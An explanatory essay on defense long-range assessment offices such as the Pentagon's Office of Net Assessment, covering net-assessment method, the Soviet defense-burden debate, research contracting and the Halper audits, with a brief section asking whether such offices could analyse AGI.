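# Long-range assessment offices in defense bureaucracies, and whether they could analyse AGI

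## What long-range assessment offices do

A long-range assessment office is a permanent government unit that mainly analyses conditions a decade or more ahead. The best-known examples work for defense and intelligence leaders: the Office of Net Assessment in the Pentagon, the UK Ministry of Defence team behind *Global Strategic Trends*, and the group at the US National Intelligence Council that wrote the *Global Trends* reports. All are tiny compared with the institutions they serve, and none commands troops or buys equipment. Their staff study how the world, or the balance between their own country and a rival, may look in twenty or thirty years, and give their findings to people with the power to act on them.

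Few other officials have the time for this. World Politics Review's *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of ‘Disruption’* says that most US policy offices and intelligence agencies concentrate on near-term threats because the politicians above them seldom look past the next election. It gives the Office of Net Assessment and the National Intelligence Council as exceptions. Yet defense ministries often make thirty-year commitments. A warship that a navy orders this year will probably still be at sea in the 2050s, so the order relies on assumptions about that decade even if nobody has analysed it.

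### How they differ from their neighbours

Intelligence agencies report on other countries. A CIA analyst may estimate how many missiles China will have in ten years, but by long custom does not judge whether American defenses would stop them. An assessment office can examine both questions. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the core mission of the Office of Net Assessment is to compare the opposing sides in a possible conflict, usually the US military and its most capable adversary. The word "net" refers to what remains after setting one side's strengths against the other's.

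Planning staff have to produce instructions. According to *The Department of Defense’s ‘Strategy’ Is More Like a Wish List* (The Bulwark, 2026), by a contributor to the Joint Staff's strategy work after the attacks of September 2001, the White House sets national goals in a National Security Strategy, the Defense Department turns them into a National Defense Strategy, and budgets, force design and training follow. Planners must therefore settle on some version of the future. Assessment staff don't have to, and they are useful partly because they keep planners from settling too early. The UK Ministry of Defence warns on its *Global Strategic Trends* web page that planners without the context such assessments provide may assume a future that fits what they already believe.

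Long-range assessment offices produce only judgments, and their readers may wait twenty years to learn whether a judgment was sound. Research agencies build things, so they can show a working device. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* describes two of the smaller agencies: the Strategic Capabilities Office, which prototypes disruptive uses of new and existing systems, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which scouts for commercial technology that the armed forces could adopt.

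These categories overlap. *Global Trends* came from inside the intelligence community, and the British unit also produced joint doctrine, the written guidance on how the armed services fight together. A unit counts as a long-range assessment office because of how far ahead it looks and what it produces, wherever it sits on the organisation chart.

### Five terms and one question

Practitioners use several terms that sound alike. The invented answers below show how the terms differ, using the question of whether submarines will still be able to hide in 2045. The question matters to the United States and Britain, which keep nuclear weapons on submarines because an enemy cannot reliably find them.

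*Horizon scanning* is the routine search for early signs of change. An analyst might log a physics paper on a more sensitive magnetic detector, or a coastguard's order for two hundred underwater drones. Neither item proves anything yet, but other analysts can work from the log.

A *forecast* puts a probability or a value on one outcome, for example a 20 per cent chance that by 2045 some navy can follow a submerged missile submarine for a week without losing it. People can check that forecast against events in 2045, and by checking many forecasts they can tell good forecasters from poor ones.

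*Foresight* is structured thinking about several possible futures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) assumes that nobody can predict the future, and aims to help readers reduce bias and the risk of surprise. A foresight team would ask what a navy should do if the sea stays opaque, if new sensors make it transparent to everybody, or if only one country gets those sensors, and then look for choices that work in all three cases. Such work is hard to evaluate afterwards, because whatever happens will probably resemble one of the futures it considered.

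A *scenario* is a description of one possible future that planners use to test their plans, without claiming it is the most likely one. For example, a scenario might describe a 2045 in which cheap sensors line the floor of the North Atlantic and a British captain learns that a rival government has published his vessel's location. Planners would then ask which orders and alliances would still make sense. *Global Strategic Trends* and the 2021 edition of *Global Trends* each contain five scenarios. In the foreword to the latter, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* team states that its scenarios are meant to widen readers' sense of what is possible and are not predictions.

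*Net assessment* compares how two or more rivals stand and are changing relative to each other, to find problems and opportunities rather than to recommend a programme. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the office's original task. The staff were to assess the state of the military competition with the Soviet Union and how it was changing, where the United States had advantages and disadvantages, and the likely sources of trouble and opportunity.

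An assessor studying submarines would compare how quiet each fleet is, how fast each side's detection is improving, and how much each side depends on its submarines staying hidden. Suppose American submarines are quieter than Chinese ones, but the United States relies on submarines for a far larger share of its nuclear deterrent than China does. If both navies then acquired the same better sensors, the United States would be hurt more. An assessor who only counted submarines, or studied only the Chinese navy, would miss this.

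Real publications mix these kinds of work. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* separates "structural forces", which it treats as partly forecastable from data, from less certain developments and from scenarios. The structural forces are demographics, the environment, economics and technology, and the council claims in the foreword to have a reasonable degree of confidence in its projections for all four. That confidence is doubtful for technology. Demographers could count the people who will be twenty or older in 2040, because they were all alive when the council published in March 2021, but nobody could do the same for the inventions of the 2030s. The UK Ministry of Defence is more cautious about technology. It lists the pace of technical research among its large uncertainties and suggests that how people and states adapt may matter more than the technical questions.

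### The three main cases

The Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973, after an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then defense secretary. Andrew Marshall, the founding director, ran it until 2015, when Jim Baker, a retired Air Force colonel, took over. The office looks twenty to thirty years ahead. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, it has a staff of about a dozen civilians and officers and costs $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion.

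The secretary of defense is both the office's sponsor and its main reader. Much of the work is secret, and the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the same report, recalled that some products went to only one or two people. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging the office's record, and some of those who vouch for it have worked there. Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member who wrote the CNAS article, credits the office with reshaping American strategic thinking, while Senator Chuck Grassley calls it wasteful and ineffective. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025, in a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). He restored it in reduced form that October.

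*Global Strategic Trends* is a public report from the UK Ministry of Defence. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre at Shrivenham, which the ministry calls its think tank, published the first edition in 2003. The seventh edition, published in 2024, covers the period to 2055 and sets out six large drivers of change, with 22 trends beneath them. The ministry writes the report for people who develop long-term plans and policies across the British government and its allies, rather than for a single official, and states that the findings are not official policy.

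The centre had outside help. A contract notice from the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) offered £2 million for research services over the four years from April 2022, or £500,000 a year. That is far less than the Office of Net Assessment costs, though it is the value of one contract rather than the centre's whole budget. Officers and civilians from five other countries, including Brazil and Finland, also worked on the seventh edition. The ministry has since reorganised the centre twice, first as Defence Futures in July 2024 and later as Defence Futures and Force Design.

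The National Intelligence Council, an analytical group in the office of the US director of national intelligence, produced the *Global Trends* reports. Its usual job is to consolidate the views of the country's 18 intelligence agencies. That work has slowed since the CIA stopped co-writing assessments in 2025, according to sources in *‘Little lily pads’* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, though the director's office says output is close to its historic level.

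The Strategic Futures Group, a team inside the National Intelligence Council, published *Global Trends* every four years from 1997. Each edition looked about two decades ahead, and the team timed it for the start of a presidential term, when a new administration writes its security strategy. The council made the reports public, took no policy positions in them, and did not present them as the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. The seventh edition, published in March 2021, was the last. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scrapped both the next report and the team, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

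The Office of Net Assessment has had one reader who really mattered, while the two public series have had many readers, none of whom had to respond.

### How the Pentagon decides

The defense budget follows an annual cycle. The Army, Navy, Air Force and the smaller services each draft a five-year spending programme. The secretary's staff review the drafts, and the president sends Congress a combined request, usually early in the calendar year. Congress then votes the money for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October, though it is often late. According to a news item that ran beside Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*, legislators were still arguing over the totals for fiscal 2027 as a shutdown deadline approached, and a senior Democratic senator expected a defense figure closer to $1 trillion.

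An assessment of 2045 does not fit naturally into this cycle. Its findings have an effect only if somebody writes them into a five-year programme, and the services that draft the programmes have money and careers invested in the weapons they already own. A finding that aircraft carriers will lose their value is bad news for a large part of the Navy. The Office of Net Assessment bypassed the services by sending its findings directly to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that, as the CNAS article explains, the bureaucracy could not block or weaken them.

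Direct access usually depends on rank. A *principal staff assistant* is a Pentagon official who reports directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and the office's director was one for most of the office's life. Other officials report through an intermediary, who can edit or withhold their message. But an official can lose the rank and keep the access. In January 2026 Hegseth took separate principal staff assistant status away from the director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, yet MeriTalk reported that the director would continue to work directly with the secretary and deputy secretary. The department's chief technology officer would supply that office's administrative support and resources, which would give the technology officer some influence over it regardless of the formal reporting lines.

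The top officials also change, because the secretary, the deputy and most of the officials just below them are political appointees who usually leave with the president or earlier. Career civil servants and military officers stay. A small advisory unit therefore depends on a *patron*, a senior official whose personal interest gives it access, protection and an audience. Donald Rumsfeld was a patron in the early 2000s, when he relied heavily on Marshall for ideas about fast, precise warfare. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser says the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and relationship with the director.

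The legislature can protect an office more firmly by passing an act that requires it to exist. A minister or secretary cannot abolish such a *statutory office* alone. Without an act, an incoming secretary could close the office with a memo.

### AGI, transformative AI and the question

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and people who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often talking about different things. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effects on the economy and on power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. A narrow system that could find every submarine in the ocean would upset the military balance without being general. A general system might change little for some years if armed forces were slow to adopt it.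 Net assessment is about relative power, so transformative AI is the more relevant concept, but much of the public debate uses the term AGI.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone. Researchers and companies normally use "artificial superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level general intelligence, but a US government document from late 2026 may use almost the same words for software that soldiers already have.

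Long-range assessment offices were built to study slow change and have weak authority, so it is unclear whether they could analyse AI. Fleets and populations change slowly enough that a report stays useful for years. *Global Trends* came out every four years, and six years passed between the sixth and seventh editions of *Global Strategic Trends*. AI can change a great deal in less time, and specialists disagree about where it is heading. An office that can only persuade also needs time to convince a secretary, which it may not have if the technology changes within a single budget cycle. However, the staff of such an office are used to studying both rivals together and have no weapons programme of their own to defend. Either the method or the institution could also fail on its own. Net assessment might suit AI but need a different institution, or a well-placed office might find that its usual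 comparisons no longer work.

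## How a net assessment is made

In April 1972 Andrew Marshall, then an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, published a report on long-term competition with the Soviet Union. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of the report's summary, argues that the United States was in a prolonged arms race and should work out what that contest consisted of and clarify its own goals, so as to become a strong competitor. Planners who think this way have to decide where to spend over decades and judge how the other side will respond to that spending.

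Marshall joined the National Security Council staff the same year. In March 1973 the White House's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* ordered a paper to define the new work. Marshall's group wrote the paper, and in June Kissinger relayed President Nixon's approval in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. The group wanted net assessment to provide "diagnosis" of emerging problems and opportunities, and thought that existing study methods would be adequate.

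There is no textbook on net assessment, so the steps have to come from the founding memoranda, the Pentagon's later directive and two accounts of the practice. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) draws on declassified papers and interviews with current and former staff. Bracken wrote *Net Assessment* (2006), a practical guide for military officers, after many years of working with practitioners.

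### Choosing the competition and the period

An assessment begins with a worry at the top of government, which the staff turn into a comparison narrow enough to study. In 1973 Marshall proposed asking whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse or better, and what caused it. The staff can then pick a region, such as central Europe, or a kind of warfare, such as naval or nuclear. The first national assessment had a very broad subject, as Kissinger (1973), in *National Security Study Memorandum 186*, asked what it cost each superpower to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. He told the Pentagon to start with ground forces and gave it two months for a first report.

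Whoever picks the subject of a net assessment has considerable influence over the result. In *Program for National Net Assessment*, Marshall (1973) objected to negotiating a definitive list of first topics with other officials because such a list would have limited Kissinger's options. Late that year, the power to commission assessments passed to the secretary of defense.

Analysts can go wrong here by studying the wrong rival. Bracken gives the example of General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler while Toyota and Nissan prepared to take its customers. Analysts can also fail to ask the question at all. Bracken heard the strategist Herman Kahn tell Pentagon officials that his institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war, because two junior staff had spent a couple of days on it and the whole Defense Department had given it less thought than that.

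The staff also have to choose a period to assess, which should be long enough for slow changes to add up. When Bracken wrote, China had more than 800 missiles facing Taiwan, up from almost none twenty years earlier, though the change in any one year was small. According to Skypek, before the office existed, a group that compared American and Soviet nuclear forces for President Eisenhower typically looked no more than two years ahead. A longer period is harder to assess because more of what will matter in it does not exist yet. In 1973, for example, an assessor who could count Soviet tank divisions could only guess at the electronics of 1993.

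### Comparing the two sides

*Director of Net Assessment* (2009), the Department of Defense directive that served as the office's charter, defines net assessment as covering the military, technological, political, economic and other factors that govern the relative military capability of nations. Marshall's 1973 list was more concrete. He wanted to compare weapons and forces, but also doctrine, training, logistics, how each side designed its equipment and how its buying habits affected cost and delay. This step produces a description of both sides' strengths and weaknesses in the same terms.

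Counting weapons alone is a poor way to judge military strength. Marshall's standard example was the German attack of 1940. An assessor who had counted tanks would have predicted a stalemate, since the two sides were roughly equal in size and equipment. The Germans defeated the French and British because they had better ideas about how to use what they had.

The usual failure, though, is missing information. In the 1950s RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because nobody had told them that Soviet long-range bombers had unreliable engines and that few could have reached the United States. According to Bracken, very few intelligence officials knew this, and security rules kept them from sharing it. The armed services can also withhold data on their own forces, and have reason to when a civilian office might use it to criticise their readiness. The directive gave the director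 authority to obtain reports and a duty to maintain a library of historical intelligence and data on American forces, but it could not make the services keep accurate records.

Next the staff trace how each comparison has changed and project the trends forward, looking for points at which the balance could shift suddenly. Skypek imagines a country that buys combat aircraft for a decade but can't afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows, it buys the munitions, and its neighbour faces a new threat within a few years. In a real case from 1976, Marshall argued that as Soviet missiles became more accurate, American missiles in fixed silos would become more vulnerable and the American threat of retaliation would weaken. He could argue this from an existing trend, without predicting an invention. Extrapolation fails when a trend changes or when analysts have measured the wrong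 thing from the start.

The comparison and the trends together should show *asymmetries*, differences between the two sides that are large enough to matter. One side may be strong where the other is weak, or may be prone to a particular misjudgment. Many come from organisations rather than geography or technology. Bracken says the Soviet Union never matched its weapons efficiently to American weaknesses, because the design bureaus with the most political influence or prestige got a disproportionate share of the money. Analysts who assumed that the resulting arsenal reflected a careful plan misunderstood Soviet strategy. The opposite mistake is to treat every difference as a weakness, when a foreign army that trains in an unfamiliar way may have found another way to be effective.

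### The rival's view and the diagnosis

Net assessors then try to describe the balance as the rival sees it, since a government acts on its own estimate, right or wrong. Marshall wrote in 1982 that Soviet planners probably assumed different scenarios and objectives from American planners, and used different calculations and measures of effectiveness. Two honest staffs could therefore look at the same missiles and disagree about who was ahead. Assessors draw on the rival's military writings, exercises and spending, and on war games in which one team plays the United States, another plays the adversary and a third acts as referee.

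Perceptions can also lag well behind events. Bracken cites the journalist John Gunther, who wrote in October 1941, after interviewing leaders across Asia and elsewhere, that everyone knew Britain to be the strongest military power in Asia. Japan proved this wrong within months. An assessor would still have needed to know what those leaders believed in order to predict how they would behave. This step is the hardest to check, because the rival's real assessments are secret. American officers who play a Soviet or Chinese team may also assume that the other side reasons as they do, which analysts call *mirror-imaging*.

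The finished assessment sets out problems and opportunities for senior officials but does not recommend a strategy, because, according to Bracken, choosing one is the policymaker's job. Avoiding recommendations also has a practical advantage, since a small office that recommended cancelling a particular ship would make an enemy of the Navy, whose data it needs.

An assessment that makes no recommendations is easy to ignore, however. Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, had Eisenhower's evaluation group abolished partly because he thought its last report was an inadequate basis for planning guidance. Such an assessment can also act as an implicit recommendation. Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, told Skypek that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent the office's late-1970s findings on the nuclear balance to the White House, and that officials there used them in Presidential Directive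 59. The directive, issued in 1980, called for explicit targeting of the Soviet leadership, which fitted Marshall's existing doubts about American nuclear doctrine.

### The Soviet defense burden

A country's *defense burden* is its military spending divided by its national output. In the 1970s American analysts argued at length about the Soviet figure, because it would help them estimate how long the Soviet Union could keep competing. A country that spends 6 per cent of its output on defense can probably continue for decades, but one that spends 20 per cent is giving up a great deal of investment and consumption, and its leaders may eventually have to choose between these and military spending.

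The ratio is very sensitive to errors in either number, as some invented figures show.

| Estimate | Military spending | National output | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Output halved | 60 | 500 | 12% |
| Military spending doubled | 120 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Both changes | 120 | 500 | 24% |

The army is the same in every row, and only the analyst's estimate of economic output changes. If output is half what the analyst first thought, the army takes twice the share of it.

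Neither number was easy to find. Walsh writes that nobody could say what a rouble was really worth against a dollar, that several Soviet ministries shared the military effort, and that the state was secretive. CIA analysts worked around the secrecy by counting things such as ships, aircraft and men. They estimated what many of these would have cost to produce in the United States, then converted the dollars into roubles with a ratio meant to reflect how efficient Soviet industry was. For years they assumed that Soviet arms factories were very efficient, which kept the estimated rouble cost low.

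Marshall criticised these estimates in a letter and paper for the staff of a congressional committee (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). Past CIA studies had put the burden at 6 to 8 per cent of gross national product, but he thought 10 to 20 per cent more likely. Much of his argument was that the estimates left out some costs and priced others too low. The Soviet state steered its best scientists into military research, and their wages only partly reflected the loss to civilian industry. Civilian organisations helped pay for training that prepared young people for military service and used an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 instructors. By a cautious estimate, forces in the Soviet Far East cost about 50 per cent more than similar forces elsewhere in the country.

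His best evidence was about efficiency. When CIA analysts studied cost figures in Soviet maritime publications, they found that the basic structure of major warships cost more than twice as many roubles as they had assumed. Other new intelligence suggested that total Soviet defense spending in several years had been about double the American estimates.

The CIA revised its figures in 1976. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article from the period, reports that the agency's older series showed the burden falling from about 12 per cent in the mid-1950s to about 6 per cent in the mid-1970s. The revised figures put it at 11 to 13 per cent for 1970 to 1975, flat or declining slightly. Some outside experts thought even this was too low and believed the burden was rising. A decade later the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency moved closer to this view. The Los Angeles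 Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* gives their joint estimate as 12 to 14 per cent in the early 1970s and 15 to 17 per cent in the early 1980s. In the year that article appeared, the Pentagon's budget was 6.7 per cent of American output.

Marshall was right about the direction of the error, and a year early. But the top of his range was twice the bottom, so a wide variety of outcomes would have proved him right. His 1975 argument was also mainly about military costs, the numerator of the fraction. The denominator, Soviet output, was no easier to estimate, because analysts had to value it in the same unreliable rouble prices.

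Marshall separated the *burden* of Soviet military spending on the economy from the *size* of the Soviet military effort, which can be compared with the American effort in a single currency. If a factory uses twice the resources to build the same warship, the economy bears a greater burden for the same fleet. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* put the dollar cost of Soviet defense programmes at about $93 billion in 1974, 20 per cent above American outlays. Marshall thought the true gap was at least that large. He said the American figures included pensions and other benefits that added little to fighting power, which made the American effort look larger than it was.

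Marshall also objected that even a perfect estimate would not show how heavy the burden felt to the people who could reduce it, which is what matters in a competition. Military spending that hurt Soviet consumers might benefit a minister who ran tank factories, and a constant share of output could feel heavier each year if leaders badly wanted the money for something else. CIA analysts knew this too, and in their paper they separated "objective" measures of the burden from subjective ones. Neither they nor Marshall could observe how the Soviet leadership weighed the two.

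### Making a rival spend

In a *cost-imposing strategy*, a government chooses its forces partly to make a rival spend more, ideally on things that do the government little harm. The standard example is the American bomber force.

Balzer (2024) recounts that Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending and concluded that the German invasion had left the Soviets predisposed to invest heavily in air defense. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had a separate air defense service, which held a pre-eminent place in its defense establishment. As long as American bombers could plausibly reach Soviet cities, the service's commanders had a strong case for more radars, interceptors and missiles along an enormous border. Money spent on these could not go to weapons that threatened Western Europe or the United States, so on this view a new American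 bomber was worth buying even if it never flew a mission.

Supporters of the strategy cite the Soviet Union's heavy spending on air defense as a success, but American bombers did not necessarily cause that spending. Suppose the United States spends 10 a year on bombers and the Soviet Union spends 20 on defenses against them. If Soviet planners would have spent 17 anyway, out of fear and habit, the American outlay of 10 has caused only 3 in additional Soviet spending. A figure like 17 is believable because Loftus and Marshall themselves saw the Soviet preference for air defense as a legacy of 1941. A stronger predisposition makes Soviet purchases easier to predict, but it also means that the bombers caused less of the spending.

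The overall spending figures don't help the case much. The paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense shows Soviet military activity growing steadily from at least 1964, while comparable American spending fell in real terms between 1969 and 1973. Soviet leaders evidently weren't just matching American budgets. Soviet military growth then slowed from 1974. According to the Los Angeles Times, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have found the external threat manageable. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the United States was frightening them into ruinous purchases. These figures are totals, though, and air defense could have followed a different path.

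The Soviet Union also benefited from its spending on air defenses. They would have shot down American aircraft in a war, and they forced the United States to pay for bombers that could get past them. The evidence supports the claim that Marshall and Loftus understood where Soviet money tended to go. It does not establish how much Soviet spending shifted in response to American bombers, let alone that the bombers helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union.

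### Method or judgment

In 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that civilians should not be doing military assessments, a complaint that was partly about jurisdiction. He also objected that net assessment remained ill-defined, and that complaint has never quite gone away.

Some writers treat net assessment as a proper method. The Forge's *Net assessment*, an Australian defense article, calls it a method and notes that Australia's 2023 strategic review recommended it. Skypek takes four "pillars" from the political scientist Eliot Cohen: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He also says that assessors have wide creative licence to choose their questions and techniques, and that people learn the work more by apprenticeship than by study.

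Bracken calls net assessment a practice, rather than an art or a science. His guide teaches analysts to pay attention to six things: how the two sides' organisations interact, long spans of time, important questions that others have neglected, bureaucratic behaviour, asymmetries, and the many parts of a strategy that have to work together. Analysts use scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgment. Bracken distrusts complex computer models because he thinks they hide uncertainty and rest on assumptions chosen to make the modelling easier. He also says game theory has never proved very useful.

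Some of Marshall's own statements support the sceptics. In 1972 he believed that the analytic methods for good assessments did not exist, and that the most productive resource was "sustained hard intellectual effort". Two years later, in a memo released by the Department of Defense (1974), he judged the message of a naval net assessment essentially correct even though its measures were "still rather crude" and a moderately sophisticated critic could partly discredit them. The theory was also unsettled. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) described two schools of thought about how such competitions work, one borrowed from business planning and the other from economics.

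Bracken compares net assessors with Wall Street investors, who all see the same company accounts but earn different returns. The comparison suggests that judgment matters more than method, but it is too generous to the assessors. Skill is hard to tell from luck even among investors, who see their results every day. An assessor may wait twenty years for a result and produce only a few dozen assessments in a career. A fairer test would give two separate teams the same data and see whether they found the same asymmetries, but Bracken reports no such trial.

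The steps work as a checklist that would prompt an analyst to ask about the bombers' engines, or about what Soviet leaders thought of their own budget. Someone still has to choose the question and decide which of thirty asymmetries matters, and for four decades Marshall did much of that himself, with help from the outside researchers he paid. Cohen argued that civilians should run such offices partly because military officers change jobs every two or three years, too soon for this kind of work. That turnover would matter less if a newly arrived officer could do the work by following the written steps.

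## The outside researchers paid by the Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment buys much of its research because its staff of a dozen can't study the Chinese economy, Russian politics and the future of naval warfare on their own. Think tanks, consulting firms, universities and individual scholars write studies for it, run war games and hold workshops. The staff decide what to buy and use the results in their own assessments.

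CNAS puts the research budget at roughly $20 million a year. Grassley (2020) calculated from budget documents that the office had an average of about $17 million a year from 2007 to 2019, with a low of about $9 million in 2014. Contract records account for only part of this money. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) counted 92 contracts worth $35.4 million between October 2015 and December 2020, or about $6.7 million a year. The auditors left out research that the office bought from federally funded research centres, because the office did not administer those contracts.

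It is hard to say who received the most money. In January 2020 Senator Chuck Grassley asked the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) for the title and cost of every project over five years. According to his office's *Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse* (2025), ONA sent him a list but classified all of it. The auditors found the government's public contract database incomplete, and they identified contracts by number, not by recipient.

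The two best-documented recipients are Stefan Halper and Long Term Strategy Group. Halper, a Cambridge academic, won four contracts worth about $1.05 million. Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consulting firm headed by Jacqueline Newmyer Deal, received contracts totalling $11 million, according to a staff member's lawyer quoted by The Washington Times (2018).

### One study, from question to reader

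The office finds most of its researchers through a *broad agency announcement*, an open invitation to propose research on topics that interest it. The topics have included space, future naval warfare, war games and "machine intelligence", which covers machine learning and robotics. Each announcement stays open for five years. Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm, collects the proposals and passes them on in batches five times a year. Two or three advisers in the office grade each proposal, and a board that includes the director chooses among them. A contracting officer at Washington Headquarters Services then signs the contract.

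The Defense Department ordinarily writes the statement of work, which sets out what a contractor must do, but under an announcement of this kind the contractor's proposal becomes the statement of work. The office can therefore buy an idea that nobody on its staff has had, but the bidder largely frames the question and sets how the answer will be judged.

In 2016 Halper proposed to study how a slowing Chinese economy would affect India and American interests, with a second study on China's smaller neighbours in South Asia. According to DoD OIG's *Research Project on DoD Office of Net Assessment Contract Management* (2019), the office's analysts rated all four of the proposals Halper made over the years acceptable or outstanding. James Baker, the director, and two colleagues decided to hire him, and Washington Headquarters Services awarded him $411,575 in September 2016.

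Halper worked partly as a commissioning editor. For the first study he had to obtain eight papers from other experts and write a longer analysis of his own. The papers arrived about three weeks late, and his analysis came about two months early. For the second study he supplied three papers although the contract required only two, and he charged nothing for them. The finished work covered the rivalry between China and India, the Indian Ocean, and conditions in Bangladesh, Myanmar and Sri Lanka.

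Staff then read the studies for their content. The inspector general's account mentions no readers outside the office. Others may have seen the studies or learned of their findings indirectly, because staff use contractors' research in the assessments they send to the secretary and deputy secretary. The account doesn't show whether the studies, for which Halper eventually billed $405,575, influenced any decision.

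### Former staff and their influence

The office also spread its ideas through people who had worked there. In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on its staff, wrote an assessment of the "military-technical revolution" that helped start a long debate about how new technology would change war. After leaving the Army he became president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that has also done research for the office. He served on the National Defense Panel and the Defense Policy Board, which advised senior officials. James Roche, who worked for Marshall in the 1970s, later led the Democratic staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and was secretary of the Air Force from 2001 to 2005. Former staff could use what they had learned in the office without citing a classified paper, and pass it on to colleagues who had never heard of net assessment.

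Former staff could also protect the office. Krepinevich and Barry Watts published a biography of Marshall in 2015, and Krepinevich defended the office in print when Hegseth closed it in 2025. Both men knew the classified work better than almost any outsider, but the office had also shaped their careers. It is hard to measure how much this network protected the office, which may have survived simply because it was small and cheap.

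Critics saw the same network as a closed circle in which the office hired people it already knew. Anyone could answer an open announcement, which counts against the charge, but an open competition can still favour people the office knows. The audit doesn't settle the question, because the auditors checked whether officials had followed contracting rules, not whether the office favoured its friends. For nine of the 23 contracts they examined, the files at Washington Headquarters Services lacked the memo explaining the award.

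The usual argument for hiring outsiders is that they can say things serving officers cannot. Krepinevich's career shows why. In 1986, while still in the Army, he published a book arguing that it had fought the Vietnam War wrongly. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, after a retired general's scathing review he had no chance of commanding a combat unit again. A think-tank author doesn't need a promotion from the Army, but he may well want another contract from the Office of Net Assessment, which gives him a reason not to tell its director that a favourite idea is wrong.

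### The Halper contracts

In January 2019 Grassley asked the inspector general to examine all of Halper's contracts. The results are easiest to see side by side.

| Year awarded | Subject | Value | Footnotes | Footnotes citing Halper's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | China's use of psychological, media and legal warfare | $197,626 | 461 | 11 |
| 2014 | China in 2030 | $204,000 | 595 | 1 |
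| 2015 | Russian-Chinese relations | $244,960 | 851 | 0 |
| 2016 | China, India and South Asia | $411,575 | 348 | 0 |

Halper delivered every study at or below the contract price and, apart from the eight late papers, on time. DoD OIG was troubled by how little the office knew about how he did the work. His proposals promised interviews with people including a former Russian deputy foreign minister and a former secretary of the Navy. Only 12 of the 2,255 footnotes in his studies cited an interview he had conducted. In the first study he claimed to have interviewed 69 people, but left out the transcripts because of their length. The office had no documents to show that any interview had taken place.

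His travel was also poorly documented. For the 2016 contract he proposed trips to London, Beijing, Delhi and Colombo, but billed $23,525 for trips to Delhi, London, Cambridge and Tokyo. Somebody else had paid for part of the Tokyo trip, but the staff could not say who.

None of this proves that Halper invented interviews, since officials often talk on condition that nobody cites them. Grassley (2020) made a stronger accusation in a letter to the office, citing a newspaper report that many of the people Halper listed as sources denied having contributed. Baker maintained that the work was "high quality" and met the terms of the contract.

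The staff said in their defense that they cared more about the information in a study than about where the author had travelled or whom he had met. This is a fair reason to keep a useful study, but it does not justify paying for interviews and travel without checking them. The staff also did not compare finished studies with the statement of work. They said the same gaps existed with other contractors, which weakens the suspicion that the office made special allowances for Halper.

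That suspicion arose from Halper's work as an FBI informant in 2016. He spoke with at least three members of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grassley says Pentagon failed to meet demand for info on contracts*. One of them was George Papadopoulos, whom Halper paid $3,000 for an energy research project in the month he won his largest Pentagon contract. Grassley asked the office to confirm that contract money had not supported the FBI's investigation. The inspector general had taken up his request to look into whether the contracts were used for partisan purposes, but the resulting memo contains no finding that they were.

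### Adam Lovinger

Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had complained about Halper and the other contractors before Grassley did. In 2016 he told Baker that the office was buying expensive academic papers instead of producing classified net assessments, according to The Washington Times (2019). He also objected to the Long Term Strategy Group contracts.

Washington Headquarters Services suspended Lovinger's security clearance in May 2017. That December the Pentagon's clearance adjudicators said he had helped leak a story about a confidential report. The Washington Times (2018) describes further charges that he had misled his superiors about a contractor's clearance and improperly opened the office's computer files while working at the White House. Lovinger denied wrongdoing. Naval investigators who interviewed a former contractor about the leak reported nothing of concern.

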